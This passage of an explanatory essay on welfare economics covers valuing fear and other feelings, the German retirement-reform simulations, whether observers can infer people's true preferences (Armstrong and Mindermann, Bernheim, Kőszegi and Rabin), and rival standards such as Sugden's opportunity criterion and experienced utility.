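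Portney then changes the story so that a factory has contaminated the water and is being sued. He asks whether readers who valued the benefit at $1,000,000 a year would also make the factory pay that much in damages, even though nobody can find evidence of harm to health. A reader could reasonably refuse, because although the residents' fear makes them worse off in both cases, whether the factory owes them money also depends on what it did and whether it was at fault.

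### A price for a day of fear

We can't put a monetary value on the fear in Happyville just by asking residents what they would pay to get rid of it, because they think they would also be paying to avoid cancer. In *Fear Assessment*, Adler (2004) proposes treating fear the way regulators already treat minor physical complaints such as headaches and coughs. Regulators would predict how many days of fear a policy would prevent and multiply that by a standard price per day, which researchers would estimate by interviewing people about what they would pay.

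Suppose each resident of Happyville is afraid on 60 days a year, and the standard price of a day of fear is $8. The fear costs $480 per resident a year, or $480,000 for the town. A treatment system that ends the fear is worth building if it costs $300,000 a year but not if it costs $700,000, even though the residents would happily pay that much.

Adler's method has the advantage of counting the feeling without relying on the belief that causes it. It also fits how we treat pain, since we don't ask whether a patient has a good reason for her headache. Using the same price per day of fear for everyone is crude, because an hour of mild unease and a night of panic might both count as one day, but regulators face the same problem when they price headaches.

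Fear responds to policy differently from a headache, though. If the town builds an expensive treatment system, some residents may conclude that the water was dangerous and worry about the years they spent drinking it. People can also create fear on purpose. A water filter company could frighten residents and then cite their fear as a reason to subsidise filters.

Reason's *Fear Factor* describes an experiment by Sunstein and Zeckhauser in which an emotional story about cancer quadrupled what students said they would pay to escape a one-in-a-million risk, though the risk itself was the same. The students may have offered some of the extra money for relief from the fear the story caused, and some because they had stopped thinking about how small the risk was. Only the relief would be a benefit of removing the risk, and we can't tell from their answers how much of the money was for that.

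Sunstein and Zeckhauser think that public fear of tiny risks has led to regulations whose costs far exceed their benefits, and they want officials to use cost-benefit analysis as a check. But in Happyville, the result of that analysis depends on whether the official includes the fear. If she leaves it out, the costs of even a very cheap system will exceed its benefits.

### Driving to be safe

Relieving one person's fear can put people in danger. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove long distances to avoid flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. Other researchers have questioned how much of the rise in deaths came from people switching from planes to cars.

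Driving may not have been a mistake for everyone who chose it. Suppose that driving to his sister's adds 7 in a million to Tom's chance of dying, and that he would pay $10 to avoid each one-in-a-million chance. The extra danger costs him $70. If the petrol and extra time cost him another $100, driving is worse than flying by $170, not counting his fear. If he would pay $200 to avoid the fear he would feel on the plane, he is $30 better off driving, and he can reasonably choose to drive even if he knows exactly how dangerous the roads are.

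This calculation covers only Tom, but his driving also puts other road users at risk. Many of the people who drove in 2001 were probably not like him. Some must have thought flying was more dangerous than driving, and would have flown if they had known the figures. Some of their fear was also reasonable, since nobody could rule out more attacks. But if some of them knew the risks and drove to avoid hours of terror, we can't treat every extra death on the roads as the result of an error.

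### Getting rid of the fear

Tom could also try to overcome his fear. *Exposure Therapy*, an essay on helping people who stay frightened after accepting the facts, recommends the treatment it is named after, in which patients gradually face what they fear until it frightens them less. Suppose Tom flies four times a year and his fear on each flight is as bad for him as losing $200. A course of treatment that costs $1,500, including the unpleasantness, would then pay for itself in about two years. If it works, treatment is much better than driving everywhere or being miserable on planes.

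Petula might get over her worry just by taking the later train. Suppose the worry lowers her welfare by 8 a day in the first week, and by 1 less each week after that. The nudge then makes her slightly worse off in the first week, makes no difference in the second, and makes her better off after that, by 7 a day in the ninth week. A planner who asked her after three days would conclude that the nudge had failed. But some people's worry doesn't fade, and for them the planner would be right. To judge the policy, we need to know how the feeling changes over time, and we can't learn that from Petula's preference between the two trains on Monday morning.

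We also need to know whether a person wants to lose the feeling. Tom would be delighted never to feel afraid on a plane again. Sarah, the football supporter, is sad whenever her team loses, arguably for no good reason, since the result makes no practical difference to her life. But she probably wouldn't take a pill to stop caring. A widow may not want to lose her grief either, even if it lasts longer than her friends think reasonable. A standard based on preferences handles these cases well, because it can count an unpleasant feeling as part of a life someone wants.

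There are also fears that a government should neither relieve nor pay for, even when they are sincere. If some residents of a street are frightened because a family of another race has moved in, their fear is unpleasant and makes their lives worse. But hardly anyone would take this as a reason to make the family leave. Harsanyi excluded malice and resentment from the total that morality should maximise, and we could exclude this fear in the same way. We could still accept that the fear makes the neighbours worse off, because how well off they are is a separate question from what anyone should do for them.

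### Policies that cause feelings

Some policies work by making people feel something. A gym that posts its members' attendance on the wall relies on pride and shame to get them to exercise.

Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, developed a way to measure in money what people gain or lose when others can see how they have behaved. In their experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour, public recognition always motivated people to do more, but it made those who did well significantly better off and those who did badly significantly worse off. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the original results by rerunning the analysis for the part of the study in which students and online participants worked at a task.

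Suppose that posting attendance gets each of a gym's 100 members to do extra exercise worth £2 to them. The 50 most regular members feel proud, which is worth £5 to each of them, and the other 50 feel ashamed, which is as bad for each of them as losing £9. An economist who counted only the exercise would report a gain of £200. Counting the feelings adds £250 for pride and subtracts £450 for shame, so the net gain is zero. A member who rarely comes because she works nights has no good reason to be ashamed, but she may still hate seeing her name at the bottom of the list.

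Butera and colleagues value these feelings in money, as economists do with other things people want or want to avoid. Their study therefore suggests that economists can count feelings and still measure welfare by preferences. It also shows why an average may mislead, because a policy can leave the average member no better or worse off while making many people miserable.

### Is a loss worse because it feels worse?

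Loss aversion may explain why the students who already owned mugs valued them so highly, and it could also be a matter of feeling. If giving up a mug hurts, part of the seller's price is compensation for the hurt. Economists include that part of the price if they treat loss aversion as a preference and ignore it if they treat loss aversion as a bias.

In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2025) work out how much this decision matters for German pensions. Many Germans retire exactly at the official "normal retirement age", and financial incentives don't explain why. Reck and Seibold suggest that people compare their own retirement age with the normal one, so working past the normal age feels like losing leisure they were due. They write a worker's welfare as the ordinary value of her income and leisure plus π times the felt gain or loss, where π is 1 if the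 feeling counts and 0 if it is only a bias. They regard this choice as a value judgement, so they calculate the results for both.

They simulated two reforms. One raises the normal retirement age from 65 to 66. The other raises the bonus for each year that people delay their pension beyond the normal age from 6 to about 10.4 per cent. Each would make people retire about four and a half months later on average. The effects, in euros per retiree, were:

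| | Later normal age | Bigger bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Public finances | +10,000 | −1,700 |
| Workers' consumption | +600 | +12,100 |
| Burden of extra work | −3,000 | −2,200 |
| **Total if felt losses don't count** | **+7,600** | **+8,200** |
| Felt loss from working longer | −6,800 | −8,700 |
| Relief from the later normal age | +7,900 | 0 |
| **Total if felt losses count** | **+8,700** | **−500** |

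Whether the bigger bonus improves welfare depends on the value judgement. If felt losses are a bias, people have been retiring too early, and the bonus corrects the mistake. But if those losses count, people have been retiring at about the right time for them, and the bonus pays them to retire later, which they will dislike.

Raising the normal retirement age looks good whether or not felt losses count. People work longer, which feels like a loss, but they also compare themselves with a later retirement age. A woman who retires at 66 used to be a year late and is now on time, so she no longer feels that she has lost a year of leisure, although she has as much as before. The bonus would have made that feeling worse. Most of the total gain goes to the public finances, however. The later normal age also reduces pensions, which is the main reason that workers themselves lose about €2,400 each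 if felt losses don't count and about €1,300 if they do. Reck and Seibold's published 2026 version again finds modest increases in the normal age beneficial and the effect of financial incentives ambiguous.

Taken literally, the simplest version of the model implies that the government should set the normal retirement age as high as possible, because nobody would then feel they had worked too long. Reck and Seibold don't recommend this. Some people may also compare their income with what they would have had by working until the normal age, so a higher one would make them feel poorer when they retired. People might also stop taking the normal age seriously if it were 80.

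Whether a real feeling should count is a value judgement, but it is a question of fact whether people have that feeling. Reck and Seibold infer the size of the felt loss from how many people retire exactly at the normal age, which shows how strongly that age influences their decisions but not how they feel if they carry on working. A man might retire at 65 because it seems the natural thing to do, even though he would hardly have minded working another six months. If most people are like him, the €8,700 that makes the bigger bonus a bad policy is much too large, even for someone who thinks that every feeling counts.

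## Can an observer find out someone's true preferences?

An observer who wants to satisfy other people's true preferences can see what they choose but has to work out which choices were errors. Reck and Seibold had a similar problem. They could see when Germans retired but not how they felt about working longer, so they calculated the effects of each reform twice. If the observer can identify errors only by using her own opinion of what people ought to want, the standard loses part of its appeal. Harsanyi liked it because it relied only on the person's own values, and Sunstein and Thaler promised to make people better off as judged by themselves.

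### Luke at the bank

Lecouteux gives the example of Luke, a bank customer who takes €200 in cash rather than an asset with a one-in-three chance of being worth €600, but won't sell the asset for €200 once he has it. The asset's average value is also €200 (600 ÷ 3), so neither choice costs him money on average.

Psychologists usually explain such answers by how people think about gains and losses. When the bank offers Luke the cash, he sees two possible gains. Once he has the asset, he thinks of the €600 as his, so selling feels like a certain loss of €400, while keeping it gives him some chance of losing nothing. Suppose the pleasure of a gain and the pain of a loss both grow with the square root of the amount. The cash then feels worth √200 ≈ 14.1 and the chance of €600 only √600 ÷ 3 ≈ 8.2, so he takes the cash. Once he has the asset, selling it feels like −√400 = −20 and keeping it like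 −√600 × ⅔ ≈ −16.3, so he keeps it.

This may explain both answers, but it doesn't tell the bank manager, Carla, which of them to respect. At least four accounts of Luke's true preferences fit what he did:

| Luke's true preference | Taking the cash | Keeping the asset | What Carla should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: he prefers the €200 | Correct | Mistake | Offer him the cash or the asset |
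| Risk-seeking: he prefers the asset | Mistake | Correct | Give him the asset first |
| Indifferent | Correct | Correct | Either |
| No preference between them | Not a mistake | Not a mistake | His preferences can't guide her |

Carla could look at Luke's past decisions. In Lecouteux's example, he has usually taken risks with his money, so she concludes that he truly likes risk and gives him the asset first. But a man who was neutral about risk could have the same record if he always slightly underestimated his possible losses, and seeing more decisions wouldn't help her distinguish the two. Carla might also treat his cautious answer as the real one because she believes that sensible people protect their savings.

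Lecouteux points out that economists who want to help people satisfy their true preferences mostly conclude that people should be slimmer, stop smoking and save more. He thinks these are reasonable aims. But if neglecting the long term is always an error, we could equally conclude that everyone truly wants to be a vegetarian and cycle to work.

### Going round in a circle

Carla can't tell which of Luke's answers was a mistake until she knows his true preference, and she can't infer that preference until she knows which answer was a mistake. Bernheim finds this circularity in much of behavioural economics.

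A better theory of behaviour may not reveal people's true preferences. Bernheim imagines two economists, Norman and Norma, who agree on exactly how people choose. Both think people score each option on two scales, rule out those below some threshold on the first, and pick the remaining option that scores highest on the second. Norman thinks the first scale measures how good an option is and the second how eye-catching it is. Norma thinks the reverse. If a customer picks cake when both cake and fruit pass the threshold, Norma concludes that cake is better for him, while Norman concludes only that he found it more eye-catching.

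Watching more customers won't settle the argument, because Norman and Norma predict the same choices. They could ask customers how happy they are with what they got, but Bernheim suspects that good options also tend to be eye-catching, so reported happiness would probably rise with both scores.

Bernheim argues that an economist who blames a choice on an error should be able to describe a setting in which the error goes away. Suppose Norman never orders salad, and a colleague says that Norman truly prefers it but that habit stops him from ordering it. If Norman wouldn't order salad in any situation, however much someone disrupted his routine, Bernheim doubts that salad would make Norman better off by Norman's own judgement.

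### Any preferences fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of the problem. They model a person as a set of preferences and a decision process, which turns those preferences into behaviour and includes her skills and biases. They show that any behaviour could result from any preferences, given some decision process, because one possible process produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

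Here are three explanations of Luke that fit everything he does:

- He has no preferences at all and simply behaves this way.
- He is perfectly rational, and what he wants is to do exactly what he does, including taking the cash in one case and keeping the asset in the other.
- He wants the opposite of all this and unfailingly picks whatever he wants least.

More observation can't rule any of these out, because the theorem holds even if we already know what Luke would do in every situation.

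When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that this doesn't help. The three silly explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, because they add almost nothing to a description of Luke's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is probably longer, because it would have to specify when each of his biases operates and how strongly. They do prove that reversing both the preferences and the decision process in any explanation gives another that is about equally simple. We therefore can't use simplicity even to determine whether Luke likes money or hates it.

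Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. They infer that people share assumptions that were not learned from behaviour alone, which they call normative assumptions.

The theorem shows that an observer has to assume something, but some assumptions are much safer than others. When Bernheim pulls a tourist out of the path of a London bus, he assumes that the tourist wants to live, and hardly anyone would accuse him of imposing his values. Carla's view of how much risk a bank customer should take is much easier to dispute.

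Economists who believe that people never make mistakes also need assumptions to infer preferences from choices. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, imagine a perfectly rational person who would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option, but who prefers cake whenever she has a choice. She would always choose the cake, so an observer could never learn from her choices that she would rather have no way of avoiding death. We dismiss this possibility using common sense rather than evidence from her choices.

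### Subtracting the bias

One way to recover true preferences is to model people's errors and then correct for them. In 2001, the economists Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed such a method for health surveys.

Suppose an interviewer asks a woman with a chronic illness to imagine an operation that would either cure her or kill her, and she says she would need an 80 per cent chance of a cure to accept it. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, her life with the illness then has a value of 0.8 under expected utility theory (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0). The interviewer can also reverse the question by describing an operation with an 80 per cent chance of success and asking which illness would be as bad as having the operation. If she were consistent, she would name her own illness. People usually name a milder one, so the same state of health gets a different value depending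 on which question is asked.

Bleichrodt and his colleagues blame this partly on loss aversion. In the first question, the woman treats her present life as something she already has, so dying counts as a loss and she gives it extra weight. If losses count double and her life with the illness is worth u, she will be indifferent about the operation when

0.8 × (1 − u) = 2 × 0.2 × u,

which gives u = 0.67. The researchers also correct for probability weighting, which is people's tendency to give some chances more or less weight than the stated probability warrants. They first fit a model containing both biases to people's answers, then keep the values it assigns to states of health and switch the biases off.

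When they tried this on survey data, the answers to the two kinds of question came much closer together. This is good evidence that loss aversion helps cause the gap, but not that 0.67 is the woman's true valuation. She may dread losing the years she has and, after careful thought, still want an 80 per cent chance before risking them. Lecouteux adds that nobody has a complete list of biases, so what remains after an economist removes two may still contain a third.

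The result also depends on which model the economist chooses. In the square-root example, Luke is cautious about gains because each extra euro above his starting point adds less pleasure than the one before. Kahneman and Tversky's theory of risky choice includes this effect, and an economist who regards it as a bias will remove it. Luke would then compare €200 with €600 ÷ 3 and be indifferent. Bleichrodt and his colleagues leave out this effect and treat a person's attitude to her final wealth or health as part of her true preferences, so under their method Luke's caution could count as a true preference. The economist can't tell from Luke's two answers which treatment is right.

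### Choosing from a list

Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein describe each choice by the options available and by a frame, any detail of the situation that affects the choice but not the person's welfare. The order of dishes on a menu is normally part of the frame. An economist then assumes some process by which frames distort choices and works out which rankings of the options could have produced the choices she observed.

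Suppose a tourist has a list of three restaurants, Alba, Bella and Carlo, and picks Bella. If she read the whole list carefully, she likes Bella best. If she reads from the top and stops at the first place that seems good enough, we learn only that Alba wasn't good enough, because she never got as far as Carlo. But if she reads this way and picks Bella again when the list is reversed, she must also have rejected Carlo, so Bella is her favourite. An observer with the right theory of how she reads lists can therefore identify her favourite from two choices. If she always picks the middle item to save time, however, we learn nothing from these choices about which restaurant she prefers.

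Bernheim complains that Rubinstein and Salant assume their model of lists is correct without saying what evidence would confirm it. He suggests tracking people's eyes to see whether they look at the later items, or paying them to recall what was on the list. Such evidence would help with the tourist but not much with Luke, who has only two options and has considered both.

An observer must also decide which details belong in the frame. Lecouteux quotes Rubinstein and Salant as saying that it must be "clear to an observer" that these details do not affect welfare. That is easy to accept for the order of a list. But if selling the asset would really feel like a loss to Luke, the difference between the bank's two offers may affect his welfare.

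### What bets reveal

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, look for mistakes in people's beliefs, because we can often compare a belief with the facts. They find a bet in which it is obvious what someone wants, use her choice to infer what she believes, and compare her belief with the true odds. If the two differ, they look for a general theory that explains her mistake and use it to interpret her other choices.

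In one of their examples, a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads three times. She can choose a bet that pays $120 if the next flip is heads and $90 if it is tails, or one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. Both bets have the same top prize, but the first has the better consolation prize. She picks the second. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and when she has seen no flips she takes the better bet. Unless she enjoys money more when the coin lands on a different side than before, she must believe that tails is "due" after a run of heads, which psychologists call the gambler's fallacy.

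Once we know about her mistake, we can learn what she likes from choices that would otherwise be puzzling. After three heads, she turns down a bet that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and takes one that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. She gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, which she wrongly thinks is more likely, so she must prefer oranges. A planner who knew this would just give her oranges.

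This is an impressive result from very weak assumptions. Kőszegi and Rabin also use it to answer the objection that economists who correct people's mistakes impose their own values. They infer what the woman wants from what she does, and would have concluded that she likes apples if she had chosen differently.

But the method needs known odds and a person who values money equally whatever happens. Football supporters don't meet the second condition, since they value money won by betting against their own team at less than its face value. Luke also may not have a false belief for the method to detect.

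Kőszegi and Rabin accept that mistakes are sometimes hard to tell from rational choices. People who move to a richer neighbourhood may end up less happy because their neighbours have more than they do. Some may have expected this and moved anyway, because they didn't want to base their decisions on envy. Others may have wrongly assumed that they would go on comparing themselves with their old neighbours. An observer can't distinguish the two groups just by seeing that they moved and became less happy, but asking them beforehand how they expected to feel could help.

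### Does practice help?

Economists could let people make the same choice many times and treat the option they eventually settle on as their true preference. Pareto took this approach to the shopper who learns how much bread to buy.

The economist Ken Binmore applied a similar idea to the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Beginners tend to offer a fair share and to reject unfair offers out of resentment. Binmore thinks that with practice they learn that rejecting offers in anger loses them money. But players who make low offers learn even faster that they lose money when others keep refusing, so the outcome isn't the one that a theory of purely selfish players predicts.

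Lecouteux objects that this interpretation assumes the players want as much money as possible. A player who gradually stops rejecting low offers may have discovered that she cares only about money. Or she may still want equal shares but have started copying everyone else or doing what she thinks the experimenter wants. Her choices would settle down in either case. Someone also has to decide when she has had enough practice, and an observer who expects selfishness will be tempted to end the practice when she looks selfish.

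Practice is more informative when people get clear feedback on something they already want. If Luke tried two routes to work for a month, we could reasonably trust his final choice. But he could accept and refuse the bank's offers a hundred times without learning how much risk he ought to like.

### Checking what people understand

Bernheim avoids the circularity by asking people factual questions. Suppose Norma would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she has passed a physics test. We can't tell whether she is too pessimistic, because nobody knows her real chances. But if we ask what share of her recent science tests she passed, and she says 70 per cent when the true figure is 90, we know she has misremembered. If she would pay $80 once someone reminds her, and further questions reveal no other errors, Bernheim would use $80 as the ticket's value to her. The economist doesn't need an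 opinion about physics or about how much risk Norma should take.

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, measure how much people can lose by misunderstanding a choice. In their experiment, people valued the same investment under two descriptions. One description might be $24 in 15 days, and the other $10 growing at 6 per cent a day for 15 days, which comes to about $24. Suppose a woman would pay $18 given the first description but only $14 given the second. If she sees only the second and the price is $15, she will turn down something worth $18 to her. Her misunderstanding can cost her at most $4, the gap between the two valuations.

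The researchers don't need to know whether $18 is the right price for $24 in a fortnight. Perhaps she is too impatient, and would otherwise pay $22.50 and $17.50, a gap of $5 instead of $4. But if impatience shrinks every gap in roughly the same proportion, they can still tell which of two courses on compound interest does more to reduce her losses. They must assume, however, that she understands the simple description.

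Their experiment also shows why a test of knowledge isn't enough. One lesson on compound interest raised people's test scores but, on average, didn't bring their two valuations of the investments closer together. It made people value the investments more highly, which looked like an improvement because people tend to underestimate compound growth, but it also raised the valuations of people who had been overestimating it. When the researchers cut most of the substance and kept the inspirational parts, such as a remark attributed to Einstein about the power of compound interest, valuations rose about as much, while test scores hardly changed. Only a version with practice questions and individual feedback improved people's decisions.

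Economists sometimes treat choices as mistakes without checking that they are. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till. They treated the purchases made without the tax on the tag as the mistaken ones, but their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim suggests that a tag showing the tax may instead make people dwell on handing money to the government. Perhaps shoppers did forget the tax while choosing, but the researchers would need to show that.

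Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even a comprehension test relies on assumptions, because answering a question is also behaviour. But we only have to assume that people mostly mean what they say and would rather not act on false beliefs. These assumptions are much weaker than a view about how much people should save.

The tests identify some errors, probably including many of the expensive ones, but they don't identify Luke's true preference. If Carla asked him before each choice about the asset's possible values and their chances, he could answer correctly and still choose as he did. Similarly, participants in many experiments on risk see the exact prizes and probabilities, yet their choices still change with the wording.

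### Tidying instead of discovering

Sugden thinks that Bleichrodt and his colleagues' method makes more sense if we stop treating it as a search for true preferences. A health service has to decide which treatments to fund, and the public can reasonably expect it to be consistent. If patients' answers conflict, officials have to reconcile them, which Sugden calls regularisation. The officials choose a model that describes the answers fairly well, the rules of consistency that their own decisions should obey, and a way of getting from the model to those rules. They don't have to claim that any patient made an error.

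Bleichrodt and his colleagues partly shared this view. They wrote that the inconsistencies reflected the limits of their survey questions, not irrationality in the respondents, and that it would be better to talk through the conflicting answers with each person.

Officials still can't revise people's preferences however they like. One sensible rule is that they should leave a person's preferences alone if these are already consistent. But they have to choose between methods. They could model the biases and remove their effects, or look for the consistent set of preferences closest to people's actual answers, and these methods might give different values. Sugden argues that officials make such choices themselves and should defend them openly.

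This suits a health service, or a financial adviser whose client wants a coherent plan, better than it suits a cafeteria. Joe can decide what to have for lunch without anyone making his preferences consistent. Under Sugden's approach, the director may still steer him towards fruit, but she can't justify it by saying she has discovered what he really wants.

Being open about the correction also lets officials check whether it changes their decision. Suppose the woman with the chronic illness would live with it for another ten years, and the health service pays up to £20,000 for each extra year of full health. If a year with the illness is worth 0.8 of a year in full health, a safe cure gives her the equivalent of 2 extra healthy years, worth £40,000. If it is worth 0.67, the cure gives her about 3.3, worth about £67,000. The service should pay for a £30,000 cure on either figure. If the cure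 costs £50,000, officials should disclose that the decision depends on whether they correct for her loss aversion.

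## What could replace true preferences as the standard?

Economists and philosophers have proposed several other standards for judging the welfare of people whose choices conflict. To compare them, suppose a stranger offers Grace $5 for a mug she owns. She refuses, because she wouldn't sell it for less than $7.12. But if she had no mug and could choose between a mug and cash, she would take any sum above $3.12. (These are the median values for sellers and choosers in the mug experiment. They came from different students but are treated here as one person's.) Is she better off with the mug or with the $5?

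If we measure a person's welfare by her true preferences, we have to know which option she would prefer if she made no errors. The rival standards don't require us to know this, but some of them don't tell us which option is better for her.

### Only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel's method excludes choices based on misunderstandings, then counts one option as better only if the person never picks the other when both are available. Grace understands both the mug and the money and has chosen each over the other, so neither counts as better for her.

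We might expect a cleverer rule to do more with the same choices. Bernheim sets three requirements for any such rule:

- It must not rank options in a cycle.
- If the person never picks B when A is available, A must count as better than B.
- If she picks A in one of the remaining choices, nothing else on that menu may count as better than A, because the economist has already removed the mistakes.

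He proves that only his and Rangel's rule meets all three. A rule that ranked the mug above $5 would break the third requirement, because Grace has picked $5 when she could have had the mug. Ranking $5 above the mug would break it too. The third requirement therefore rules out a ranking wherever her choices conflict, and the second requires one wherever they agree, so together they settle every comparison.

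The third requirement is the most questionable. Suppose Grace keeps the mug in 99 situations out of 100 and takes $5 in the other, for no reason anyone can identify. Because of that one exception, the economist can't say that the mug is better for her. Bernheim would rather admit ignorance than guess, and he suggests that anyone who wants a more definite answer look for evidence that one of the choices rested on a misunderstanding.

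The choices people make after neutral advice can be useful evidence. Bernheim imagines that Norman saves nothing when left alone but saves 10 per cent of his income after seeing advertisements with happy pensioners on cruise ships. He doesn't understand the consequences in either case. After careful sessions with a neutral adviser, he would save 8 per cent, or 10 per cent if the only alternative were to save nothing. An economist can conclude from these advised choices that the advertisements make Norman better off, even though they contain no information. She doesn't need an opinion about how much people ought to save.

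The method can also give fairly precise answers when people's choices conflict. Bernheim describes a study he did with two colleagues of the default contribution rate in American workplace pensions. Workers behave as if changing the rate were extremely burdensome. The estimates of each default's effect on welfare are similar whether we take this burden at face value or attribute most of it to procrastination. This is because the burden matters only for workers who actually change their rate, and they are mostly the ones who behave as if changing it were easy.

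### Freedom to sell

Sugden proposes that we ask what Grace is free to do, rather than which option is better for her. On his opportunity criterion, one set of options is better for a person than another if it contains everything in the other set plus something else she might want. The stranger's offer lets Grace sell the mug or keep it, so it is good for her whatever she decides. A law against selling mugs would be bad for her even if she never wanted to sell.

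The criterion can also rank some gifts. If shops sell mugs for $5, giving Grace $5 is better than giving her a mug she can't resell, because she can keep the money or buy a mug with it. But if no shop sells mugs, neither gift offers everything the other does, so the criterion doesn't rank them.

Sugden argues that someone whose preferences keep changing has reason to want more freedom to act on them because she can be a responsible agent, meaning someone who identifies with all her actions, past, present and future. If Grace keeps her mug today and chooses cash over a mug next week, she regards both decisions as hers and wants to be free to make each of them. She doesn't have to think that they follow from a single ranking.

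Sugden addresses citizens who are deciding which arrangements to accept, not a planner who wants to do them good. He compares his advice with a financial adviser's. A 30-year-old choosing a pension doesn't know whether at 75 she will want a world cruise or a home for stray dogs. The adviser can still tell her that a larger pension is better for her than a smaller one, without having a view on how she should spend it.

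Because Grace can sell only if someone wants to buy, Sugden also has a criterion for groups. For any group of people and any exchange they could make with what they own, either they must be free to make it or at least one of them must already have a clearly better option. If the law stops Grace from selling her mug to a willing buyer for $5, the arrangement fails the criterion unless, say, she can already sell it to someone else for $6. Sugden shows that a competitive market in equilibrium always meets the criterion.

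### More options, but how many and for whom?

Fumagalli objects that we can seldom measure opportunity. Most policies replace some options with others, and Sugden's criterion can compare two sets of options only when one contains the other. Counting options doesn't help, since ten identical mugs offer hardly more freedom than one. We would usually consult people's preferences to judge how different the options are, but Sugden wants to leave preferences out.

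Sugden accepts that opportunity can't be measured directly. The pension example shows that we can sometimes do without a measure, but it works because money buys so many different things. A city couldn't use the same reasoning to decide whether cycle lanes provide more opportunity than car lanes.

Bernheim raised the related objection that an economy either passes or fails Sugden's test for groups, so the test can't compare two economies that both fail. Sugden concedes this and sketches an extension in which opportunity increases when groups can make more exchanges than before. Under this extension, opportunity increases if two countries that had no trade with each other open their borders and reach a common market equilibrium, even though price changes may leave some people able to buy less. The extension makes the criterion more useful, but someone who can now buy less may reasonably ask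 why this increase in opportunity is in her interest.

Bernheim also suspected that Sugden's criterion would often be as inconclusive as his own. Sugden replies that conflicts between people's choices can't undermine his criterion, because it doesn't use their actual choices. That is true, but his criterion is still inconclusive in many cases because neither set of options contains the other.

Fumagalli objects, among other things, that more options are not always good for people. Extra options take effort to compare, and some are addictive. People who know that their preferences are unstable don't always value the freedom to act on them, and many restrict what they can do later, like the drinker who on Monday locks away the wine for Friday. Sugden has held that being able to restrict one's future opportunities has no value, which is hard to believe in the drinker's case.

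Sugden had answered a similar criticism, from the economist Christian Schubert, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*. He argued that a responsible agent can still develop and change, and that people want to constrain themselves less often than Schubert suggests. He later admitted that his doubts about how often people recognise a lack of self-control in themselves were "perhaps too casual". Fumagalli thinks such cases are far from exceptional. If he is right, the responsible agent is a poor description of many people, and we would need another reason to give their momentary choices priority over their plans.

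Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo argue in *The limits of opportunity-only* (2021) that Sugden also neglects people's ability to find their way among their options. In their example, as Sugden discusses it, a hypermarket opens in a small German town, and residents might vote to keep their traditional shops yet shop at the hypermarket themselves. Sugden says that his advice is for people as shoppers and that he doesn't claim their preferences as shoppers have more authority than their preferences as voters. He concedes that he hadn't considered how the hypermarket customers' tastes might spread to other residents and weaken their sense of being in control.

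Sugden's approach also starts from what people have now, and Fumagalli points out that this may perpetuate past injustice. Someone with nothing to sell gains little from the freedom to sell. Sugden says he wouldn't impose market policies without democratic approval. But he also says that a recommendation must be in each person's interest as that person sees it, and many poor people might reject his recommendations.

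Sugden turned to opportunity as the standard because he thinks economists can't recover true preferences. Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's method survives Sugden's criticisms, so those criticisms don't give us enough reason to adopt his more radical proposal. Thoma seems right if we want to measure welfare. But someone could still prefer Sugden's criterion because she thinks that how Grace's life goes is Grace's business, and that economists should advise only on the terms of people's dealings with one another.

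Bernheim suggested that economists who correct people's errors could also address their advice to citizens. Sugden agrees up to a point. Most people would admit that they don't read the small print in insurance contracts, so they might welcome a regulator who made insurers display the important clauses prominently. But if a regulator forces manufacturers to sell more efficient cars because buyers supposedly neglect fuel costs, the regulator can appeal to the buyers' own judgement only if they agree that they neglect those costs. By the same test, we could correct Grace's price only if she agreed that something was wrong with it.

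### Adding up moments

Kahneman and two colleagues revived Jeremy Bentham's idea that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. They distinguished decision utility, the weight an option has in someone's choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. To measure the experienced utility of an episode, we would record how good or bad the person feels at each moment and add up the values.

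Suppose Grace rates her feelings from −10 to 10. The mug makes her coffee break 0.1 points better for ten minutes a day on 300 days, which comes to 0.1 × 10 × 300 = 300. The $5 from selling it would buy her a lunch that is 3 points better than usual for 30 minutes, which adds 90, but selling would also make her feel 2 points worse for 15 minutes, which subtracts 30. The total from selling is 60, so she should keep the mug. But if she would stop noticing it after 14 days, it would bring her only 14, and she should sell.

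This standard gives an answer that doesn't depend on either of her two prices. It also allows for a real difference between owners and choosers. If Grace had no mug and chose the cash, she would feel no loss, and the $5 would bring her the full 90.

Adding up moments of experience is hard to justify as a measure of welfare. Suppose one visit to the dentist gives a man ten minutes of pain at −8 per minute, a total of −80. Another gives him the same ten minutes followed by five at −3, a total of −95. He might remember the second visit as less unpleasant because it ended more gently, and choose the second treatment next time. If we add up moments, he is choosing wrongly. But we could just as well say that what matters is how he remembers the experience. Kahneman at first favoured policies that increased good experiences even if people didn't describe themselves as happier or more satisfied.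 Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev report that he later thought satisfaction with one's remembered life might matter more.

Bernheim raises the same difficulty about surveys that contact people on their phones and ask how they feel. The resulting series of ratings doesn't show how a person would trade a bad year now for a good one later. Asking her to rate her whole life doesn't easily solve the problem, because her answer depends on what the words mean to her. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma says at a party that she would be happier drinking wine, but she has a soda because she has to drive home. Her answer about happiness leaves out the drive home, which matters to her and affects her choice.

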